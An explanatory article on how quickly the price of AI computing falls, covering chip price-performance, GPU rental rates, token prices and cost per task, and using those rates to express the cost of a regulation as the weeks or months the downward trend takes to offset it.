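# How fast the price of AI computing falls, and how a regulation's cost compares with that fall

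## The quantities being compared

The price of AI computing is what a buyer pays for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. It has been falling for decades. Since the early 2010s, the performance a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two and a half years from one generation of chips to the next, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Regulation can raise the price, for example by taxing chips or requiring manufacturers to build in a security feature.

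Because the price of AI computing is falling anyway, one can express the cost of a rule as the time the usual fall in price takes to offset it. Epoch AI estimates that the chip performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, if a rule made AI chips 10% more expensive, the same amount of computing would return to its earlier price in a little under three months.

The arithmetic is short, and most of the difficulty is in getting the inputs right. People use "the price of compute" for several prices that fall at very different speeds. They also quote rates of decline in forms that look alike but mean different things.

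### Chips, operations and tokens

An AI chip is a processor designed to do a very large number of calculations at once. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which descend from chips for computer graphics, but Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips. Three Nvidia models appear often in price data: the A100 of 2020, the H100 of 2022, and the B200 from the later Blackwell generation. Analysts often compare the others with the H100.

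The unit of work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines it as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", which are numbers that a computer stores as a string of digits and an exponent. In practice, one FLOP is one addition or one multiplication. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures speed. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so an hour at that speed comes to 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. Real workloads run slower than the peak, and how much slower depends on the software, the memory and the network between chips.

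A chip's speed also depends on how many bits represent each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles the operations per second, so a chip can look twice as fast just because its maker quotes its speed in a lower-precision format. Total Processing Performance (TPP) corrects for this by multiplying peak operations per second by the bit width. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at 16 bits therefore gets the same score as one that performs twice as many at 8 bits.

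AI companies use chips for training and inference. In training, a model learns from large amounts of text, images or other data to recognise patterns and make predictions. Inference is the use of the trained model on new material, for instance to answer a question. These definitions follow USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a plain-English guide that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote for Congress. More expensive chips raise the cost of both, but a developer pays for a training run once and can spread that cost over everyone who later uses the model, while every request adds its own inference cost.

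Customers who pay for inference by usage mostly pay per token. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. Developers quote prices per million tokens and usually charge different rates for input (the text the customer sends) and output (the text the model generates). Some models also produce reasoning tokens, which are intermediate working that does not appear in the answer. OpenAI bills these as output, so a two-line reply can cost far more than the visible text alone would.

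### Four prices

**The purchase price per unit of speed** is the price of a chip divided by how fast it computes. Epoch AI puts the H100 at $26,000 in 2025, or about $26 for each trillion FLOP/s. The inverse, speed per dollar, is called price-performance. The price of the chip alone is a poor guide to the price of computing. According to Epoch AI, the price of Nvidia's leading AI chip rose about sixfold, from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022. But the later chip did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, so a unit of computing became about 94% cheaper.

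This price covers only the hardware. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar*, which presents a version of the series based on 32-bit speed, leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. Epoch AI's estimate since 2023 counts only the chip or the module that carries it, not the rest of the server.

**The rental price per GPU-hour** is what a customer pays to use one chip for one hour. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes indexes of this price for the A100, H100 and B200, all in US dollars. In mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 for the H100, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Rent has to cover electricity and buildings, which the purchase price leaves out, as well as the provider's profit, and it rises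 when chips are scarce. A B200 does much more arithmetic in an hour than an A100, so getting a price per FLOP requires dividing the rent by the chip's speed. At $2.74 an hour and full speed, a dollar buys about 1.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP on an H100.

**The list price per token** is the rate a developer posts for using a model. In the data behind *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of language model prices, the median fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. Input prices in the same data range from $0.01 to $150 per million, a 15,000-fold difference, so tokens have no single market price. The median also covers different models over time, and many of the newer ones are better than those they replaced.

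The prices customers actually pay can differ from list prices. If customers move from an expensive model to a cheap one, the average price paid falls even though no developer has changed a rate. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported a figure for prices paid from the spending-software company Ramp, which found that the effective price firms pay for tokens fell 41% between March and September 2026.

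**The price of a task done to a given standard** is the number of tokens the task takes multiplied by the price per token. Of the four quantities, it is the closest to what a user wants to buy, and it can fall while the list price rises. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to get about 27% of the problems right. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million to do the same. The number of tokens fell by a factor of more than eight, but the cost fell only about threefold, which means that each token cost nearly three times as much.

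To measure the price at fixed performance, researchers usually choose a score on a benchmark, a standardised test for AI models, and find the lowest price at which a buyer could get that score at a given date. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, find that this price fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year for leading models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Benchmarks may overstate the speed of the fall, because developers can train small, cheap models to imitate large ones, and Epoch AI cautions that such models tend to do better on benchmarks than their general ability warrants.

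The purchase price of chips affects rents, rents affect what developers charge per token, and the price per token affects the price of a task. Other things also affect each of these later prices, so a 10% rise in the price of chips leads to a smaller percentage rise in the price of a task. To express a price rise as a length of time, it therefore has to be compared with the rate of decline of the same price. Comparing a 10% rise with a price that falls fivefold a year gives three weeks, instead of the three months in the opening example. Three weeks would be correct for a rule that made finished tasks 10% more expensive, but not for one that made chips 10% more expensive, since chips are only part of what a task costs.

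*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported that token prices fell in 2026 while GPU rents rose. In November alone, the average price paid for models fell 39% and the rent of an H100 rose 6.7% (EconoTimes, *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November*, 2026). The fall in token prices would have offset the cost of a new rule within weeks, but there was no fall in GPU rents to offset it.

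### Converting between rates

Sources state the speed of a decline in several ways. The dashboard in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives the trend in chip performance per dollar as 1.49 times a year, as a doubling every 1.7 years and as 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. These are one and the same trend. If *r* is the annual gain in performance per dollar, the rest follows from it:

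| Form | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Annual gain in performance per dollar | *r* | 49% |
| Annual factor | *F* = 1 + *r* | 1.49 |
| Log rate | *g* = ln *F* | 0.399 per year |
| Doubling time | ln 2 ÷ *g* | 1.74 years |
| Orders of magnitude per year | log<sub>10</sub> *F* | 0.17 |
| Annual fall in price | 1 − 1/*F* | 33% |

The last row is easy to misread. If a dollar buys 49% more computing after a year, the price has fallen by 33%, because computing that costs $100 today will cost $100 ÷ 1.49, or about $67. A 49% price fall would bring it down to $51, and a dollar would then buy almost twice as much as before. Someone who confused the two figures would conclude that a 10% price rise disappears in seven or eight weeks, when it actually takes about twelve and a half. Similarly, a price fall of only 9.1% undoes a 10% rise, because 1.10 × 0.909 is about 1.

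The log rate is the least familiar form but the most convenient for calculation, because log rates add up over time. Two years at 0.399 make 0.798, and raising *e* (about 2.718) to that power gives a factor of 2.22, or 122% growth. Simply adding 49% twice would give 98%, which is too low. Log rates also work for parts of a year. A quarter of 0.399 is almost exactly 0.1, which corresponds to a gain of 10.5% in three months, so the 10% rise lasts slightly less than a quarter. The exact delay is the natural logarithm of 1.10 divided by the log rate: 0.095 ÷ 0.399 = 0.24 years.

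When prices fall very fast, the log rate shows differences more clearly than the percentage fall does. Gundlach and colleagues' range runs from a factor of 5 to a factor of 10 a year. Those are price falls of 80% and 90%, which sound similar, but their log rates are 1.61 and 2.30. The price halves in a little over five months at the slower rate and in about three and a half months at the faster one.

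### Two meanings of "absorbed"

The claim that the AI industry can easily absorb a rule's cost can mean either that falling computing prices will soon offset the cost, or that sellers will accept lower profit margins instead of raising prices. These two claims need separate evidence, because the rate at which computing gets cheaper doesn't show how a chipmaker sets its prices.

Suppose a rule adds $3,000 to the cost of supplying a chip that sells for $30,000. The effect on the buyer depends on how much of that cost the seller adds to the price, a share economists call the pass-through. If the seller passes on all of it, the buyer pays $33,000, and at a gain of 49% a year the trend takes about twelve and a half weeks to offset the increase. If the seller passes on half, the price rises by 5% and the delay is about six weeks. If the seller keeps the price at $30,000, the buyer faces no delay,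 but the seller earns $3,000 less on each chip.

A rule that raises the price of computing still imposes a cost after the downward trend has returned the price to its earlier level, because without the rule the price would by then be lower. As long as the full 10% increase stays in the price, a company with a fixed budget gets about 9% less computing each year than it otherwise would.

Sellers with higher margins can absorb more of a cost without raising prices. Epoch AI describes Nvidia's margins as relatively high, so Nvidia could absorb a sizeable cost. It might still raise prices, because most of the large AI companies want more chips than they can get.

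## Measuring the purchase price of computing

Researchers have to build the trend in the purchase price of computing from data on individual chips. They decide which chips to include, how to measure speed, which price to use and how much each chip should count. Then they adjust the prices for inflation and fit a straight line to the logarithm of performance per dollar. The slope of that line is the log rate *g*.

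A mistake in the data distorts the growth rate of performance per dollar only if the mistake's percentage size changes over time. If a researcher underestimates every price by 30%, performance per dollar comes out too high in every year but still grows at the right rate. The delay that a given percentage price rise causes depends on this growth rate, so it matters most that researchers measure old and new chips in the same way.

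### Choices that change the result

Estimates of how fast performance per dollar improves depend on which chips are counted. In 2022, Epoch AI compiled prices and 32-bit speeds for 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, a gain of 33% a year. The gain was 26% a year for the models that offered the best value in each month, and 40% for the 26 models that researchers had used in notable machine learning work. With so few models, the difference between the 40% figure and the full set's was not statistically significant. Epoch AI suspected that the 40% partly reflected laboratories switching to better chips.

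In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT (2026) studied a narrower set of 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released from 2007 to 2025. They chose these chips on the grounds that they do most of the world's AI work. Performance per dollar rose two to three percentage points more slowly for the most powerful chip of each year than for the whole range, because the top chips' launch prices rose by 23% a year, compared with 15% for the range.

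The measure of speed has a larger effect. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that speed per dollar rises by 31% a year for 32-bit arithmetic and 41% for 16-bit arithmetic. The gain is larger still if each chip's speed is measured at the smallest number format it supports. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted trend lines to data-centre GPUs in *To Store or To Regenerate?*, a study of whether it is cheaper to store AI-generated images or to generate them again. They found that the price of a unit of speed fell by 30% a year at 16 bits and by 41% a year at the smallest format, equivalent to gains per dollar of 43% and 69%.

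Total Processing Performance (TPP) is a compromise between these measures. US export rules define it as 2 × MAC_TOPS × bit width, where MAC_TOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. The formula includes a 2 because each step is a multiplication and an addition. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. If a chip's number formats give different values, the rules use the highest. They also ignore sparsity, a feature that doubles the advertised speed of recent chips by skipping zeros but works only when the data contain zeros in the right pattern. Counting sparsity would raise Del Sozzo and colleagues' figure from 41% to 50%.

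All these figures use peak speed. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), training runs typically reach 20% to 70% of that peak. The trend would not be affected if this share stayed the same from one chip generation to the next. But memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic, so newer chips are more likely to be idle until data arrives. Unless better software makes up for this, peak speed overstates the gain.

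Prices are harder to find than speeds, since Nvidia does not usually publish a retail price for its top chips and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues call the launch price "more of a theoretical economic notion" and had to leave about a third of their chips out of the per-dollar analysis. Epoch AI found a range of prices for the H100. Analysts quoted $25,000 to $40,000 in March 2024, and the research firm SemiAnalysis put the price at $20,000 to $23,000 that September. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that the company had sold 4 million chips of that generation for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Complete servers cost about $35,000 per chip.

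A series built on launch prices also misses later price cuts. Epoch AI assumes that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After inflation, the same chip gave buyers 25% more performance per dollar at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023. Using server prices can make the measured improvement look faster or slower, depending on whether the processors, cables and other parts around the chips make up a shrinking or growing share of the price. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman 2024), an earlier Epoch AI analysis, used server prices for leading data-centre hardware. Epoch AI explains that the analysis divided the price of an eight-chip Nvidia server by eight.

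Most studies give each chip model one data point, regardless of how many the manufacturer sold. Another method weights each model by how much buyers spent on it, which measures what the average dollar bought. A third method tracks the best value on offer. It would show a jump in late 2024, when Google's TPU v6e appeared, and then no progress through the end of 2025, because no other chip in Epoch AI's data offers better value.

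Adjusting for inflation makes the gain larger, because it raises the old prices and leaves the recent ones almost unchanged. Epoch AI estimates the gain for 2023 to 2025 at 49% a year in constant dollars and 45% in the dollars buyers paid. There is no price index for AI goods in general, so researchers have to use one made for another purpose. Our World in Data chose US consumer prices after some debate, reasoning that they at least indicate what else the money could have bought. Del Sozzo and colleagues don't adjust for inflation, which makes their figures slightly lower in comparison.

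Finally, a single straight line assumes a constant rate. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, refitted Epoch AI's data on 470 GPUs with a line that could bend in 2015. The gain was 39% a year before the bend and 21% after it, compared with the 33% Epoch AI had found for the whole period. (Coyle and Hampton's tables list their two rates as 14.2 and 8.1 "% per year", but those figures are base-10 logarithms multiplied by 100. Reading them as percentages gives less than half the true rate.) The slowdown is probably due in part to measuring only 32-bit speed, which leaves out the fast 16-bit circuits that manufacturers began adding in 2016.

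### What the average dollar bought from 2023 to 2025

The most recent estimate weights chips by spending. Epoch AI covers 24 chips: seven from Nvidia, seven from AMD, six from Google, two from Huawei and one each from Amazon and the Chinese designer Cambricon. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divides the combined performance of all the chips sold by the money spent on them:

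performance per dollar = Σ (TPP<sub>i</sub> × units<sub>i</sub>) ÷ Σ (price<sub>i</sub> × units<sub>i</sub>)

Here *i* is a chip model and units<sub>i</sub> is the number sold in the quarter. Dividing one total by the other weights each model by its share of spending. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, Nvidia's GB300 accounted for 53% of spending and the TPU v6e for less than 3%.

Over the whole period, performance per dollar rose from about 5.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> to 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> bit-operations per second, where bit-operations are the number of operations multiplied by their bit width. The fitted line rises 49% a year, the rate used in the earlier examples. Its 90% interval runs from 36% a year (doubling every 2.3 years) to 66% (doubling every 1.4 years).

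The rise was very uneven. The averages below use Epoch AI's quarterly figures for each chip. The GB200 and GB300 belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Share of spending on GB200 and GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q3 2025 | 2.27 | 72% |
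| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

Until mid-2024, average performance per dollar improved by only about 6% a year, because most of the money went to the H100, which was not getting much cheaper. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. In the last quarter of the series, the gain fell to 2.5%, since most buyers had already switched.

So 49% is an average of two very different periods. Falling prices would have needed more than a year and a half to offset a 10% price rise at 6% a year, but only about seven weeks at a doubling every year. The 49% also depends on how the trend line is drawn. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40% a year, because both lie above the fitted line while the quarters in the middle lie below it. The data cover three years and one change of generation, so it is hard to say how much of the 49% will last.

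### Google's and Amazon's chips

Google's TPU v6e provides nearly six times as much performance per dollar as the H100 in this data, and Amazon's Trainium2 more than four times as much. The main reason is that Epoch AI uses a different kind of price for them. Nvidia sells to outside customers, so the price of an H100 includes Nvidia's profit. Google and Amazon design chips mostly for their own data centres, and Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturing partners, about $4,100 for a TPU v6e and $4,000 for a Trainium2. An outside customer could not have bought the chips at those prices.

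Epoch AI estimates that a TPU v6e costs $1,600 to $1,900 to make, before the chip designer Broadcom adds its margin and sells it to Google. It estimates that a Blackwell B200, which sells for $30,000 to $40,000, costs about $6,400 to make. At the prices in the data, the TPU v6e offers more than three times the performance per dollar of the GB200, the version of the B200 that Nvidia sells with a companion processor. If both chips sold at manufacturing cost, the TPU would offer only about a third more. These rough estimates suggest that most of the gap comes from profit margins.

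The low prices have little effect on the trend. Refitting the line to only the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists separately gives a gain of 48% a year, almost the same as for all 24 chips. (These Nvidia chips include the H20, a weakened version for China with about a third of the H100's performance per dollar.) The treatment of in-house chips could matter more in future. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that Google's TPUs were due to go to outside customers such as Anthropic in 2026. Once the data include those sales at market prices, average performance per dollar could fall even if no chip gets worse or more expensive.

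### The effect of 4-bit arithmetic

The GB300 has a much larger effect on the trend because its TPP depends on the number format, while most chips have the same TPP at every format. NVIDIA raised its 4-bit speed by half compared with the previous Blackwell chip, from 10,000 to 15,000 trillion operations a second, but left its 8-bit speed at 5,000 trillion. The GB300 therefore has a TPP of 60,000 at 4 bits and 40,000 at 8 bits, and Epoch AI's figures reflect the higher value.

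The GB300 is no faster than the GB200 at 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic and costs about 15% more, though it has 50% more memory. Counting the GB300 at its 8-bit speed, with the rest of Epoch AI's data unchanged, lowers the fitted gain from 49% to about 40% a year, which is still within Epoch AI's interval. Which figure is more appropriate depends on how much AI work can run at 4 bits.

### From the P100 to the GB300

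We can check the fitted line by comparing two chips released nine years apart. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, and has roughly 200 times the performance. Its performance per dollar is therefore about 37 times as high, which works out to compound growth of 49% a year over the nine years.

This is the same rate as for 2023 to 2025, but the agreement depends on using TPP. The P100 performed about 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 304. It performed half as many operations a second at 32 bits. The GB300's 16-bit and 32-bit speeds are calculated from NVIDIA's specifications for a rack of 72 chips. The table shows the same calculation with four measures of speed. Except for TPP, the speeds are in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity.

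| Measure | P100 | GB300 | Gain in speed | Gain per dollar | Annual gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest format available (16-bit, later 4-bit) | 19 | 15,000 | 789× | 144× | 74% |
| TPP | 304 | 60,000 | 197× | 36× | 49% |
| 16-bit | 19 | 2,500 | 132× | 24× | 42% |
| 32-bit, general-purpose circuits | 9.5 | 83 | 9× | 1.6× | 5% |

Over nine years, scientists who need ordinary 32-bit arithmetic have gained very little, while people whose work runs just as well at 4 bits have gained enormously. Most AI developers fall between these extremes, so the two middle rows are the best guide for them.

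The table also helps explain why published figures for the same chips can disagree. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a seventeenfold gain in performance per dollar from the P100 to the H100. That figure matches a comparison of the H100's 8-bit speed with the P100's 16-bit speed, in which the H100 performs about 104 times as many operations per second for six times the price. Measured by TPP, or at 16 bits for both chips, the gain per dollar is a little under ninefold.

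"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, goes further in the same direction. In a 2024 version, Nvidia compared the P100's 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second with a Blackwell chip's 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, with sparsity included, and reported a thousandfold gain in eight years. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the implied growth at 138% a year. This is growth in speed per chip, and it doesn't show how much computing a dollar buys because it leaves out the chip's price.

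### Earlier estimates

Economists were measuring the cost of computing long before AI chips existed. In 2001, William Nordhaus found that performance per dollar had doubled about every 1.6 years, a gain of 54% a year. Coyle and Hampton extended his approach to the central processing units (CPUs) of ordinary computers from 2000 to 2022, using benchmarks based on real applications instead of peak speeds. On average, performance per dollar grew by 57% a year until 2005, by 23% a year over the next decade and by only 3% a year after 2015. On one of their four benchmarks, computing became more expensive after 2015.

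Coyle and Hampton then combined CPUs and GPUs into one index, but they had no data on how much of the world's computing each type did. The combined gain after 2015 was about 4% a year if GPUs made up 5% of the total by 2022, and 21% if they made up half. A price index for computing in general is therefore a poor guide to the price of AI computing, which runs mostly on GPUs and similar chips.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, was among the first to check whether computing was still getting cheaper at its old pace. Grace (2017) reported that computing had become ten times cheaper about every four years over the previous two decades, but that the same drop was now taking about twelve years. The annual gain in computing per dollar had fallen from 78% to 21%. She described the data as a mess of conflicting numbers. The underlying investigation, AI Impacts' *Recent trend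 in the cost of computing*, found that performance per dollar at the high end of the market doubled every 3.7 years.

A follow-up, AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), found that the speed of the price decline depended heavily on the type of arithmetic. A tenfold fall took 17 years at 32 bits, 10 years at 16 bits, and 5 years for 16-bit fused multiply-add, in which the chip multiplies and adds in a single step. Epoch AI later objected that the fastest trend rested on about nine data points, too few for a reliable estimate.

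The following table converts the estimates for AI chips and GPUs into annual gains in performance per dollar.

| Source | Chips | Measure of speed | Annual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2020 | GPUs over 13 years | 32-bit; 16-bit; 16-bit fused | 15%; 26%; 58% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 machine learning chips | 32-bit | 39% |
| Rahman, 2024 | Leading data-centre chips, at server prices | 16-bit and 32-bit | 30% |
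| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia data-centre chips, 2007–2025 | 32-bit; 16-bit | 31%; 41% |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | Data-centre GPUs | 16-bit; smallest format | 43%; 69% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 chips weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | TPP | 49% |

Zheng and colleagues report a 30% fall in price, which appears in the table as a 43% gain in computing per dollar. This is considerably faster than the 30% gain that Rahman reports.

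Since 2022, every estimate that uses a single number format throughout has been between 30% and 43% a year. Epoch AI's estimate is higher, at 49%, but counting the GB300 at its 8-bit speed removes most of the difference. About 40% a year is therefore easier to defend as a long-run rate. At 40%, falling prices take only about two weeks longer to offset a 10% price rise than at 49%.

### Where the gains come from

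Whether the trend continues depends on what has been driving it. The oldest source of progress is the number of transistors, the tiny switches a chip uses to compute. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, transistor counts on machine learning chips doubled every 2.9 years, and the chips' speed at 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 2.3 years. If speed rises in proportion to transistor count, the added transistors account for about four-fifths of the growth in speed.

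Until about 2004, shrinking a transistor also reduced the power it used, a relationship known as Dennard scaling. Manufacturers could fit more transistors on a chip and run them faster without overheating it. After this scaling broke down, clock speeds stalled, and designers had to gain speed by running many circuits in parallel. Parallel circuits suit AI because training and running a model consist largely of multiplications that can be done at the same time.

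A manufacturer can add transistors by making them smaller or by using more silicon. A single piece of silicon, or die, can be at most 858 square millimetres, the largest area that chipmaking machines can print at once. Nvidia has reached this limit and now joins two dies into one chip. The GB300 has 208 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, but the GB300 has only 30% more per die because the two chips are made with closely related processes. Nvidia could keep adding dies, but each one costs money to make and needs power. The GB300 draws up to 1,400 watts, twice as much as the H100. Adding silicon therefore increases a chip's speed much more than its performance per dollar.

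Smaller number formats are the source of gains closest to running out. AI developers found that models work well with less precise numbers, and chip designers moved from 32 bits to 16, 8 and then 4. In the 2023 data, chips were on average about thirteen times faster with 8-bit integers than with their ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, though some of that speedup came from specialised circuits. A 4-bit number can take only sixteen values. Nvidia's 4-bit format compensates by giving each block of sixteen numbers a shared scale factor, and the company says accuracy is often within about 1% of the 8-bit version. A 2-bit number could take only four values. Epoch AI judges that developers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025 and that formats have little or no room left to shrink.

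Specialised design produced the largest single drop in price. In 2017, Nvidia introduced tensor cores, circuits that multiply small grids of numbers in one operation instead of number by number. The first version could multiply two four-by-four grids and add a third in a single clock cycle, which takes 64 multiply-accumulate steps. At launch prices, a trillion 16-bit operations per second cost about $300 on the P100 of 2016. A year later, the price was $92 on the V100, the first chip with tensor cores, according to Zheng and colleagues. It then took seven years to fall to $18 on the B200, which means performance per dollar rose about 26% a year. Any trend that starts with the P100 includes the one-time gain from introducing tensor cores.

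Designers can still make room for AI arithmetic by removing other functions. The GB300 has very little hardware for the 64-bit arithmetic that many scientific simulations need, and its 8-bit integer speed is about a thirtieth of its 8-bit floating-point speed. Gains from this approach are limited too, because a chip has only so many other functions to remove.

Prices could also fall without any technical progress. Competition could force down the price of a chip that costs about $6,400 to make and sells for more than $30,000. The seller's margin could also grow when chips are scarce, and buyers would then benefit less from technical gains.

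Del Sozzo and colleagues find that memory bandwidth per dollar (bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory) grew by only about 8% a year, while 16-bit arithmetic per dollar grew by 41%. For work that spends most of its time waiting for data, the price of computing has therefore fallen roughly a fifth as fast as the arithmetic figures suggest.

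## Measuring the rental price of computing

Many AI companies rent their chips instead of buying them. In the long run, rents follow the purchase price, which makes up most of the cost of owning a chip, but a shortage can push rents far higher. Rents rose steeply in 2026, even though each new generation of chips still offered more computing per dollar of purchase price.

### What an hour has to earn

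The owner of a chip has to recover its purchase price with interest over the years it is in service, and has to pay for electricity. Only the hours that customers buy bring in money. The lowest rent that covers these costs is

rent = (*K* × *a* + *E*) ÷ (8,760 × *u*)

Here *K* is the price of the chip and its share of the server, *E* is the electricity bill for a year, and *u* is the share of the year's 8,760 hours that the owner sells. The factor *a* turns the purchase price into equal yearly payments, as in a mortgage. It equals *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)<sup>−*n*</sup>), where *r* is the yearly cost of capital and *n* is the number of years of service.

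For an H100 at the server price of $35,000 per chip, with five years of service and capital at 7%, the factor is 0.244, and the owner needs about $8,540 a year for the hardware. If the chip, its share of the server and the cooling together draw 1.3 kilowatts around the clock, electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $911 a year. If the owner sells 80% of the hours, the break-even rent is $1.35 an hour, before buildings, staff and profit.

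The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Break-even rent per hour |
|---|---|
| None | $1.35 |
| Hardware costs 10% more | $1.47 |
| Electricity costs 16 cents instead of 8 | $1.48 |
| Capital costs 15% instead of 7% | $1.62 |
| Owner sells 60% of the hours instead of 80% | $1.80 |
| Chip serves three years instead of five | $2.03 |

Electricity is only about a tenth of the total. A 10% rise in hardware prices raises the break-even rent by 9%, less than half the effect of the change in the cost of capital. That change is realistic. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 96% of the debt of CoreWeave, a large chip-rental company, carries 7% interest, while buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15% to 16%.

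How long a chip stays in service matters most here, and nobody knows that in advance. The investor Michael Burry argued in 2025 that big technology companies assume too long a life for their chips and so overstate their profits, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. A chip's useful life depends on what customers will still pay for it once better ones are on sale.

### From an hour to an operation

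To get a price per operation, divide the rent by the number of operations the chip performs in an hour:

price per FLOP = rent ÷ (3,600 × peak speed × share of peak achieved)

On 7 September 2026, renting a chip for an hour cost $3.28 for an H100, $4.56 for an H200 and $6.75 for a B200, according to 정, who cited the index of Ornn, a trading platform for computing. The H200 is a later version of the H100 with the same arithmetic circuits and more memory. The table uses 16-bit speeds without sparsity and assumes that a training run reaches 40% of peak speed, a typical share.

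| | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent per hour | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 |
| Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 989 | 989 | 2,250 |
| Price of 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP at full speed | $0.92 | $1.28 | $0.83 |
| Price of 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP at 40% of peak | $2.30 | $3.20 | $2.08 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.8 | 8 |
| Hourly rent per terabyte per second | $0.98 | $0.95 | $0.84 |

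A training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would cost about $23 million on H100s, $32 million on H200s and $21 million on B200s, assuming the chips run at 40% of peak. The H100 run would cost $46 million at 20% of peak and $13 million at 70%, so how well a developer's software uses the chips can affect the cost more than the choice of chip.

The H200 rents for 39% more than the H100 and does arithmetic at the same speed, but it has 43% more memory bandwidth, so the two chips cost almost the same per unit of bandwidth. When a language model writes text, bandwidth matters more than arithmetic speed, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly and spends much of its time waiting for them. The H200 also has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80. A model that takes up 100 gigabytes needs two H100s, at a total of $6.56 an hour, but fits on one H200 at $4.56.

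For 16-bit arithmetic, the B200 was only 10% cheaper than the H100. The saving was larger for customers who could use the B200's 4-bit format. Temple 8, in *The Architecture of the Future*, an investment blog, puts a B200 at about 12,300 tokens per second in that format and an H100 at about 3,000. At the September rents, a token would have cost half as much on the B200.

### Advertised and actual rents

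In mid-October, the advertised H100 rent of $3.53 was 29% higher than the $2.74 paid in actual transactions. According to EconoTimes, the advertised figure is the median of 36 rates posted by 34 providers, so a provider that rents out almost nothing counts as much as a large one. The transaction index gives more weight to larger rentals and adjusts extreme values. It also covers only "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

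Customers who rent in bulk rarely pay the posted rate. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered*, a note on the worth of the university's computing cluster, says that anyone running as much work in the cloud as the cluster handles would negotiate a discount for a long commitment. Providers also leave rates posted when they have nothing left to rent.

Both measures would show the same trend if discounts were constant, but in a shortage providers reduce their discounts before they change their posted rates. This may have happened to the H100 in early 2026. SemiAnalysis's composite index, which gives extra weight to the biggest cloud companies, stayed between $2.80 and $2.83 from January to March, while contract rents rose by about a third. The middle half of these contracts ranged from $1.50 to $2.05 in January and from $2.00 to $2.70 in March. From February on, SemiAnalysis lists H100s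 without a contract as sold out.

Averages of posted rents can also mislead because the chips on offer change. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks 75 providers and finds that the median rent for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The B300, one of the most expensive chips in that group, did not exist in October 2024, so some of the increase comes from better chips entering the group. The median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

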